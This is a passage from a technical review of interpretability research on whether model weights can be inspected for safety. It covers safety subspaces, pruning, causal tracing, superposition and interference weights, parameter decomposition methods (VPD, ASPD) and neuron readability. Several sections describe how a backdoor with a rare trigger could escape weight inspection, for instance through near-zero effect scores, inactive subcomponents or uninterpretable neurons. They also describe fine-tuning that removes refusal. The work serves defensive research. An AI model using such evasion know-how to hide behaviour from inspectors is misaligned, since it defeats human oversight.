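Safety might still have its own directions somewhere outside the top of the alignment update. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with one another. They took enough top directions from each of two updates to hold a chosen share of its energy, say k₁ directions from one and k₂ from the other, and computed

overlap = (sum of squared dot products between the two sets) / (the smaller of k₁ and k₂)

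The result is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces, the expected value is the larger of k₁ and k₂, divided by the total number of dimensions.

The measure ignores signs, so an update that adds safety and one that removes it should overlap strongly if both act on the same safety directions. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but the harmful update and the alignment update were not the closest pair at any layer of any of the five models. For the official aligned models, the closest pair was usually the maths update and the harmful one. In the models that the researchers themselves had made safe, the closest pair was the maths update and the safety update, even though the safe and harmful training answers came from the same collection.

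The result for the official models may be due only to differences in how the updates were made. The maths and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same training settings, while the developers made the alignment update through a much longer process. This does not explain the result for the other models, whose safety training also used the researchers' settings.

A bigger limitation is that the overlap is an average. If each update contributes 400 directions, a single safety direction that both share adds only 1/400, or 0.0025, to the overlap. The test provides good evidence against a large subspace reserved for safety, but it could easily miss a small one.

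In the last experiment, the researchers ran the models on maths problems and on two sets of harmful prompts, with 5,000 prompts in each, and compared the main directions of the activations. The directions for maths and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases more than those for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. A single direction could still distinguish harmful prompts without appearing among the main directions, which mostly reflect whatever varies most, such as topic and wording. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along one direction can change how often a particular model refuses. They deny only that such directions form a stable subspace specific to safety.

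### Directions that are enough for safety

A similar construction gave Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, a more encouraging result. They trained Llama-2-7B for safety and asked how many of the top pieces of the alignment update they had to add to the base model to make it as safe as the aligned one, to within one percentage point. Six per matrix were enough. They then strengthened those directions in the aligned model:

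W = W₀ + Δ_A + 1.25 PΔ_A

This made the model's safety more robust to later fine-tuning. After training on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, the original model complied with 52% of harmful requests and the strengthened model with 7%. After training on 100 harmful examples, the figures were 63% and 9%. The strengthening hardly changed how well the model did at maths after maths training.

Six directions can be enough for safety without being specific to it, because they might also carry general conversational skill. Perin and colleagues also strengthened the alignment update instead of trying to filter harm out of a later one. Still, their result shows how coarse the test by Ponkshe and colleagues was. For a matrix with 4,096 directions, the smallest subspace Ponkshe and colleagues report has about 40 directions, and the next has 1,024. If six directions were special to safety, the other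 thousand or so in the larger subspace could have hidden them.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) similarly found that different examples of refusal pushed the weights in nearly the same few directions, so a single example could replace a whole batch. This is evidence against complete entanglement, but as with *LoX*, those directions may also serve other purposes.

Training can affect how entangled a model is. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia, varying how much the internal representation of biology overlapped with those of other subjects. They then tried to make each model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one under two methods. Under a third, they lost somewhat less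 than it did. The training may have changed other things too, and forgetting biology is not the same as removing harmful behaviour. Still, the results support the practical worry behind the entanglement view, that shared structure makes it harder to remove one thing without damaging others, and they suggest that developers can reduce the sharing.

### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

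Researchers had met a similar problem with facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which looks for the layers that carry a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the original run into a few neighbouring layers of the noisy run and measures

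tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, layers restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

A large effect suggests that the information passes through those layers. Meng and colleagues used such results to choose where to edit facts with ROME, a method that changes one MLP output matrix.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

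Those percentages are a little misleading, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But ROME's success at nearly every layer is itself a problem for localisation. The researchers also tried other tasks, including erasing and reinforcing facts, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, that some happen to do so, and that an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute.

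Follow-up work is mixed on whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing matched the best layers to edit almost perfectly in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but only weakly in another (0.33). *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found tracing a useful guide in models that process speech. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025), Guo, Syed and colleagues also argue for working out the mechanism behind a fact and using it to choose edits.

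Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the doubt from facts to truthfulness. Their model had 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. They picked the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads did little, which suggests that truthfulness is located in those 16. However, when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning across the whole model. Wang and Veitch conclude that this kind of localisation offers no way of monitoring behaviour, since a change in an unrelated place can produce the same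 behaviour.

This objection has less force against pruning, because setting weights to zero gives a researcher much less freedom to install a new behaviour than an optimised edit does. But Orgad and colleagues chose weights for their effect on harmful answers, and a different set might have worked too. Searching again with the first set excluded would test this directly. Their control with the next-ranked weights is a partial version of this test. It reduced harmful answers by less, so the first set seems to matter more.

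### When the true location is known

All these studies had to infer where the model stored something. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose the location themselves. They taught models about fictional authors while updating only the output weights of a random 10% of neurons. Then they tried to remove the knowledge by changing either those neurons or a different random 10%. Across four methods and two models, they found no significant difference in how well the methods removed that knowledge and preserved the rest.

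In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a finer version of this design and reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They taught models with one and seven billion weights the personal details of invented people, confining each group of people to a random 5% of most of the model's weights. Existing removal methods targeted the right weights little better than chance, with the best scoring 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915. In the main test, on email addresses, fewer of the details it removed came back after further training. For phone and driving licence numbers, it did no better than the best ordinary method.

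Both studies can be right. A model can stop giving an answer because of changes in many different places, but the information is less likely to return if somebody changes the weights that hold it. Those weights may still be hard to find by inspection. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to look for traces that the confined training had left in the weights, and it scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing.

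### A small matrix that fits both results

A matrix with four entries can produce both the pruning results and the subspace results, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose that training on a mixture of maths and harmful answers adds an update with the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1). The first output carries a general skill at explaining steps, which is required for both maths answers and harmful answers. The second carries a signal required only for harmful answers. Suppose also that the top direction of the alignment update is (1, 0), so that P keeps the first row and discards the second.

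The energy kept is 10² / (10² + 1²), or 99%. Removing the top direction leaves only the second row, and the model loses both maths and harmful answers because both depend on the first output. A maths-only update, with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0), has the same top direction as the mixed one, so their overlap is 1. Setting the single weight in the second row to zero stops the harmful answers and leaves maths untouched, even though all three measures suggest that harm and usefulness are inseparable.

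In this example, harm still has its own direction, (0, 1), but it is too weak to reach the top of the ranking. Scattered weights can be harder to find. If 300 weights in a matrix, about as many as B-TAP pruned in Llama, each have their own row and column, they span 300 separate directions, and a handful of directions can't capture them. In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, 300 weights of typical size hold only about 0.002% of the energy. Any method that ranks directions by size will probably miss them.

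So a few weights can be necessary for harmful answers even if no dominant direction is specific to safety. The results are therefore compatible, but this does not show that real models work this way. The studies also measured different things. Harmful fine-tuning can raise a harm score just by teaching the model to stop refusing, whereas Orgad and colleagues bypassed refusal to test whether the model could write a harmful answer.

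Model size may also explain some of the disagreement. Ponkshe and colleagues tested no models with more than seven billion weights, whereas pruning worked best on larger models.

### An experiment to decide between the views

A fair test would use the same models and the same harmful behaviour for both methods. Qwen-2.5 is a good choice because its developers released base and aligned versions in several sizes. Researchers could fine-tune the aligned versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights on the mixture of maths and harmful answers, then remove different things from copies of each model:

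- individual weights chosen by B-TAP, the pruning method of Orgad and colleagues
- the top directions of the alignment update, ranked by size
- directions of the alignment update ranked by their effect on harmful answers, excluding those that matter for ordinary answers
- random weights and random directions, as controls

The third option is the important one, because the existing studies differ both in what they remove and in how they choose it. B-TAP's score for a weight, W · ∂L/∂W, has a natural equivalent for an output direction u:

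I(u) = uᵀ W (∂L/∂W)ᵀ u

As before, a negative score means removal should make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers would then compare how much harm each method removes for the same loss of general ability, both with refusal intact and with refusal disabled.

If directions ranked by their effect work as well as individual weights, safety has usable directions and the mistake was to rank them by size. If only individual weights work, the sparse view is right, but an inspector needs a list of their positions rather than a subspace. If neither removes harm without a matching loss of ability, the entanglement view is right for these models, at least as far as these two ways of dividing the weights can show.

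## The view that superposition hides what the weights do

Both sides of that dispute work with single weights or singular vectors, which an inspector can get directly from the weights. Other researchers, including teams at Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, think that neither unit matches how a model stores information. In their view, a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so each weight contributes to several unrelated functions. Some of the connections an inspector could compute from the weights may do nothing useful.

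### Three features in two dimensions

People had suspected for years that networks store features in superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration, using networks small enough to understand completely. Each network had to compress a list of made-up features, x, into a shorter vector, h, and then restore the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

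Training brings x′ as close to x as possible. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

With three equally important, rare features and two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The directions are 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The table shows the results when b is zero and each feature present has the value 1.

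| Features present | Stored vector h | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature exactly, because ReLU removes the two false readings. When two features occur together, it recovers each at half strength. All three together cancel out, so the network can't distinguish them from an empty input.

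Neither coordinate of h belongs to a single feature. Raising the first coordinate by 0.2 raises the reading for A by 0.2 and lowers those for B and C by 0.1 each. Raising the second by 0.2 doesn't change the reading for A but moves those for B and C by 0.17 in opposite directions. Deleting a whole feature also affects the others. If a researcher removes everything along A's direction, B and C end up pointing in opposite directions. Each is then read at three quarters of its strength when it occurs on its own, and the two cancel completely when they occur together.

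This kind of storage helps only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. A network could give two features a dimension each and always guess p for the third, for an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle's expected squared error, summed over the three features, is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If features are present 5% of the time, the triangle's error is 0.0039 and the alternative's is 0.0475, about twelve times as much. If they are present more than a third of the time, the triangle is worse.

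The trained networks followed this pattern. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition, because nothing removed the false readings.

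Real models have far more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Language models also have many rare features to store, such as facts about people who seldom appear in text. But Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their results would carry over to real networks.

They also described an obstacle that exists even without superposition. Somebody could multiply a model's word embeddings by any invertible matrix M and undo the change by multiplying the next weights by M⁻¹. The model would behave identically, but its weights would be different. In this sense, the coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. An MLP's neurons are different because the function σ acts on each one separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. Some researchers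 think they mostly do.

Elhage and colleagues were concerned with safety. To show that a model will never deceive anyone, a researcher would ideally list all its features and check what each one is involved in. If each feature had its own neuron, the list of neurons would serve as the list of features, but with superposition the researcher first has to find the directions that represent the features.

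### From features to connections

When features are in superposition, the weights between them must also be in superposition. Suppose one feature adds the direction u to the residual stream and a later part of the model responds to the direction v. The strength of the connection between them is the dot product v · u. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the weight file doesn't contain it. An inspector has to compute it by multiplying stored matrices.

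In the triangle network, the ideal virtual weights would connect each feature to itself with strength 1 and to the others with strength 0. The actual matrix, WᵀW, has the three 1s but has −0.5 in the other six places. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They are a side effect of representing more features than there are dimensions, and they make the model worse or at best don't help it.

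Interference is weaker in a larger space, but there are many more pairs of features. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. A thousand features at one point in the model and a thousand at a later point make a million pairs. If their directions were random, the largest dot product would be about five times the typical one, or 0.08. About 1,400 pairs would exceed 0.05 by chance, so an inspector would struggle to pick out a useful connection of that strength. Training doesn't place features at random, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

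When Olah and colleagues trained a toy network to represent 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones would not cleanly remove the interference. Training a second network from a different random start can help to tell them apart, since useful connections tend to recur while interference tends to differ. For a large language model, that would mean repeating the whole training run.

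Interference may also be less random than this suggests. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) used counterintuitive interference patterns shared by two small models to design interventions that predictably shifted the behaviour of much larger Llama and Gemma models. They did this without access to the larger models' internals.

Olah and colleagues think that alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, or at least worry much less about them than about the useful ones, though they are not fully convinced. The argument is weaker when checking a model for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, because interference changes what the model computes even if training did not favour it. Some researchers suspect that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

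### Interference in a trained transformer

Anthropic researchers had noticed that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, went unused across millions of tokens, but they had not shown that these were interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) identified specific interference weights in a transformer and measured the harm they did.

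Their model has a single layer, 2.9 million weights and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. They trained it on English text and computer code. With only one layer, most connections start or end at tokens, which don't need to be interpreted. The MLP is harder to interpret, so they described it with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP using features that are mostly easier to understand than neurons. They then multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions in the text, features and outputs, which turned the 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual ones.

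They scored these virtual weights in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the model's average prediction error rises when they remove the weight. A harmful weight has a negative score, because the model predicts better without it. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

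where s is how active the source of the connection is and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. With s equal to 1, a weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000008. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, which is 10,000 times as much.

In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the best connections from "IN", because other parts of the model give "utions" such a low score that the increase hardly matters. When they ranked the connections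 by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and both often follow "IN" in text written in capitals.

A feature's largest connections sometimes match what it responds to. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest connections favour pieces of Chinese characters. But another responds mainly to the ends of French words, and its largest connections favour Arabic script.

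A third feature responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest incoming connections come from positions in the text, but a second route through attention carries nearly the opposite signal, so the two almost cancel. The connections that matter most are negative ones from other kinds of white space, which keep the feature from responding to that white space. An inspector who examined each connection on its own would misread this feature, perhaps as a position detector, even without any interference.

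The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, effectiveness did not distinguish helpful connections from harmful ones.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's error from 3.38 by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining weights were still too many to read. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were at least slightly helpful. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about eight million, which is nearly three times the number of the model's original weights. They suspect that the remaining difficulty comes from their choice of tokens and features as units, and that better units would give a sparser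 set of virtual weights.

A strong and bizarre connection is weak evidence of tampering. Ordinary training produced a link from "IN" to "utions" that an inspector might mistake for a hidden rule somebody had planted. An inspector also cannot simply label such a connection or cut it out, because any edit to the stored weights that removes one virtual weight also changes others.

Distinguishing interference from useful connections also requires running the model. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on about 537 million tokens, more than five times as many as they had used for training. Computing helpfulness for every connection would have taken too much computing power, even in a model this small.

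Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so a backdoor's connections would score close to zero unless that text contained the trigger. Anyone who left low-scoring connections out of the analysis to remove interference would probably leave out the backdoor too.

### Splitting weights into parts

Elhage and colleagues saw two ways to deal with superposition. Developers could train models that don't use it, which is easy in toy networks but probably expensive in real ones. Researchers could also take an ordinary model and work out afterwards which directions it uses. Most work on the second approach has looked for directions in activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into parts, ideally one for each job.

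The singular value decomposition can't do this when features overlap. Suppose that a matrix copies each of the three features in the triangle. It is the sum of three simple pieces, one per feature:

AAᵀ + BBᵀ + CCᵀ = 1.5 × the identity matrix

Singular vectors split this matrix into only two pieces, which are equally strong, and any two perpendicular directions can serve as the singular vectors. Rotating the triangle leaves the matrix unchanged, so the matrix's four numbers contain no information about where the features are. An inspector can find the features only by seeing which inputs the matrix receives. The methods below therefore run the model on a lot of text, even though their results are statements about weights.

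Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each of its parts is as large as the whole model, so a thousand parts take a thousand times the memory. The user also has to guess in advance how many parts the model uses on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which has much smaller parts and uses a second network to estimate which ones the model needs for each input. SPD found the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including some that were too hard for APD.

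Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then extended the approach to a small language model. They call the new method VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ, called a subcomponent, has one input direction and one output direction, like a term in a singular value decomposition. But the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting all the subcomponents, and training keeps it small.

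At every token, a helper network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1, and training pushes as many of these values as possible towards 0. To check them, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays whole. If g is 0, the method may remove all of it, part of it or none. The model's output should stay nearly the same whatever the values of r.

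SPD and VPD both pick values of r at random, but VPD also searches for the values that do the most damage. Suppose 500 subcomponents each raise the score of some word by 0.1 and another 500 each lower it by 0.1. Removing a random share of each typically changes the score by about 0.9, and removing all of them changes nothing, so the subcomponents look unimportant. An adversary can raise the score by 50 by removing only the subcomponents that lower it.

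The strict test also rules out decompositions that have a separate part for every training example, used only on that example. Such a decomposition would reproduce the model's answers perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. It fails the test because any mixture of the unused parts may be switched on, and the parts made for other examples would then interfere with the answer.

### What VPD found in a small language model

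The test model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights, and left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000. Each token needed an average of 205 of the used subcomponents, or 2.1%.

Many of these subcomponents have a clear role. One in the second layer responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but". To test this more systematically, the researchers showed a language model several examples that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, as long as the researchers ignored very low importance values.

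VPD also seems to find a roughly fixed number of parts. When researchers varied its capacity from half to four times the original, it kept using 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. Transcoders used more features when given more capacity. A stable count would help with tracking, because a label is of little use if the part it refers to splits whenever someone repeats the analysis with different settings.

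The decomposition is much less complete than one would expect from the count. The original model has a prediction error of 2.71, and all the subcomponents without Δ have an error of 2.72. With only the subcomponents that have some importance for the current token, the error is 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. This result is respectable compared with other methods, but those subcomponents leave out most of what the model learned in the rest of its training.

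The parts that VPD labels unimportant aren't always safe to ignore. After a 20-step search for the most damaging way to remove them, the model's predictions differed from the original by 0.83, where 0 means no change. After 320 steps, they differed by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues say the method should be more robust than this, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They don't aim for complete robustness, because an adversary can always add up small amounts of noise from unused parts. An inspector could not yet rely on VPD to show that part of a model is irrelevant to a behaviour.

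### Jobs that span attention heads

Researchers usually study a transformer's attention one head at a time. In VPD's decomposition of this model, most subcomponents of the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, have substantial weight in every head of their layer.

Attending to the previous token is one example. One head in the second layer does this most clearly, and a researcher would normally label it the previous-token head. VPD instead traced the behaviour to one subcomponent in the query matrix, active on 97% of tokens, and one in the key matrix, active on nearly 100%. Both are strongest in that head but have considerable weight in others, so marking only that head would miss part of the mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had little effect.

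In another case study, a model given the text "< u , v" predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents from its MLPs lowers this to 0.046. The model still predicts a closing bracket, but no longer one of the right shape.

Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce the prediction with everything else switched off. They found a set of 14, but it failed completely when an adversary switched some of the others back on. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier in the same text, an adversarial search kept 162 subcomponents.

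The two kinds of test can give very different results. Removing certain attention subcomponents from the full model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so they are clearly important there. But removing the same subcomponents from the reduced model, where everything outside the set is switched off, left the probability close to 1.

The VPD team says in its LessWrong announcement that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding the part of a network behind a behaviour. The doubt applies mainly to claims that a small part is enough to produce a behaviour. Orgad and colleagues claimed only that the weights they identified are necessary for harmful answers, which can be true even if they didn't find the whole mechanism. But the number of weights they identified is not a reliable measure of the mechanism's size.

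Superposition doesn't contradict the pruning results. B-TAP measures how a weight affects the answers rather than trying to interpret the weight itself, and a weight with several functions can still matter much more for one than for the others. The side effects, such as Llama starting to refuse harmless questions about money, are roughly what one would expect if some of the pruned weights had other functions.

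### An edit by hand

If the parts are real, a person should be able to change one and predict what will happen. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, such as ":o", without changing what it does with colons elsewhere. A rule for all colons would not work, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

The researchers found six subcomponents in one MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and rarely to anything else. In one of these, they kept the input direction and replaced the output direction with a direction that raises the score of "o". This edit changes only one subcomponent, but it can alter all 2.4 million weights in the matrix.

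The edit worked, though ordinary training worked about as well or better. For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters on the same matrix to make the same change. With 10 examples, an adapter disturbed the surrounding text less than the edit but caused more side effects elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better than the edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them. The experiment therefore shows that VPD can sometimes find a part that a person can understand and change, but not how often a behaviour has a part of its own. The behaviours they studied involved pronouns, brackets and emoticons, none of which is a safety problem.

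### Objections to the method

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are a sum of parts, one for each job. Olah and colleagues doubt that this always holds. Suppose a network has to double two features, which it stores as opposites along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Splitting it into two weights of 1 would give each feature half the required weight, and giving each feature its own weight of 2 would add up to 4. The single weight could be called one part with one job, but when jobs share only some of their weights, it is much less clear what the parts are.

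Bushnaq and colleagues found a related problem in which some early subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. The researchers added a penalty on subcomponents that are often active, which encourages the method to split such cases, but they aren't sure this is the best solution.

The parts also communicate through the same narrow residual stream. Turner and colleagues point out that connections between subcomponents will therefore contain the same kind of interference as connections between features. A good decomposition could show an inspector what each part does, but a strong connection between two parts could still be meaningless.

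Some behaviours may be hard to separate in principle, because VPD distinguishes parts by when the model uses them. It can find a part that is active on every token, as it did with attention to the previous token. But the team acknowledges that if many mechanisms in one layer were active on all text, the method would have trouble telling them apart. A general disposition, such as a tendency to flatter the user, might depend on mechanisms like these, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger would seldom be active.

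### The distance to large models

The team's announcement describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. So far it has decomposed only 28 million weights. An eight-billion-weight model has nearly 300 times as many, and frontier models are much larger. The helper network that estimates importance also takes a lot of compute. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

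VPD did poorly in its first independent test on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with the paper's own method, ASPD. In Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights, VPD's parts scored 0.20 on a similar odd-one-out test, the same as guessing, while ASPD's scored 0.62. VPD's parts also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD's. VPD's creators might have been able to tune it better, but the gap is large.

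ASPD differs from VPD in two main ways. It ties each part of a matrix to a feature in the model's activations, so that the part is active exactly when the feature is. It also checks the parts against the matrix's own output instead of the model's final output, which gives a much more direct training signal when many layers separate the two. Adding the same check to VPD improved its results, though not to the level of ASPD.

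ASPD has less protection than VPD against parts that merely fit the data, because Cao and colleagues left out VPD's tests with removed parts after finding that the tests had mixed or negative effects on the results. ASPD also has to reproduce everything a matrix outputs, so it may use some of its parts for signals that later layers ignore.

ASPD has been applied to Qwen-3-8B, but only to a single attention matrix, and each decomposition took two billion tokens of training. An eight-billion-weight Llama model has 224 large matrices, so decomposing all of them this way would take about 450 billion tokens, not counting any work to study how the parts work together.

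Both methods learn which parts of a model matter from the text they run on, so if that text never contains a backdoor's trigger, scaling them up won't by itself reveal the backdoor. VPD has to account for all the weights, though, so the backdoor's weights must end up either in subcomponents that are never active or in the leftover Δ. An inspector could check both places for anything suspiciously large. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest decomposing only the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original, which would leave much less to search.

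## The view that individual neurons can be read after all

Researchers turned to methods such as VPD partly because they had given up on reading a model's own neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons' early interpretability scores were low. In the small model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater had no idea what it did. Also in 2023, OpenAI researchers had language models explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure.

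In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up too early on reading individual neurons. If they are right, weight inspection gets easier in one respect, because every neuron is already in the weight file. Nobody has to train a second network to find the neurons, and two people inspecting the same model will start from the same list.

### How researchers misread the first examples

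Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, makes the broadest case for this view, which he presents as a working hypothesis in an informal essay. The essay begins with the examples that first persuaded people otherwise. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The most famous example of superposition was a circuit (a group of connected neurons) that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs.

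The researchers originally thought the network was storing information about the car in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the connections came from ordinary generalisation and composition. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with a structure that suggests such storage.

The other early evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that was the field's standard test case. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and an architecture that made the later layers overflow. To check, Cammarata retrained the network with newer improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

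Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, individual neurons in the smallest versions should have responded to unrelated things instead.

This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons need not produce arbitrary mixtures, but language models require separate evidence. They have far more rare facts to store than an image classifier does, and rare features led to superposition in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

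### What counts as one job

Most current language models have a slightly more complicated MLP than the one described earlier. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and p, and its activation on a residual stream vector h is

a = SiLU(g · h) × (p · h)

SiLU is close to zero for very negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor acts as a gate. If g · h is 3 and p · h is −2, the activation a is −5.7. If g · h is −5 instead, a is 0.07. The neuron then adds its output vector w, multiplied by a, to the stream. Because a can be positive or negative, one neuron can do two different things, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately.

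Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, suggest that about 90% of poles do a single main job, though many of these jobs have minor offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%. Models with up to trillions of weights gave similar results.

The offshoots usually come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". During training, it came to respond to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", where those letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it responded to two unrelated things.

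This kind of reasoning can explain away too much, because a determined person can find a link between almost any two things. Watching a neuron develop over training is a real test, but it requires copies of the model from different stages. Without them, whoever judges the neuron has to guess at its history.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is imprecise because it changes with how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a judge could call these one subject or several. The auditing tool also erred in the other direction, listing some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations as unrelated because it used only the preceding text and not the next word, which was "boat".

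For someone looking for a backdoor, the few poles that nobody understands matter more than the exact share that are understood. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2% to 4% that nobody understands come to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, easily enough to contain a backdoor.

### Ignoring the weak activations

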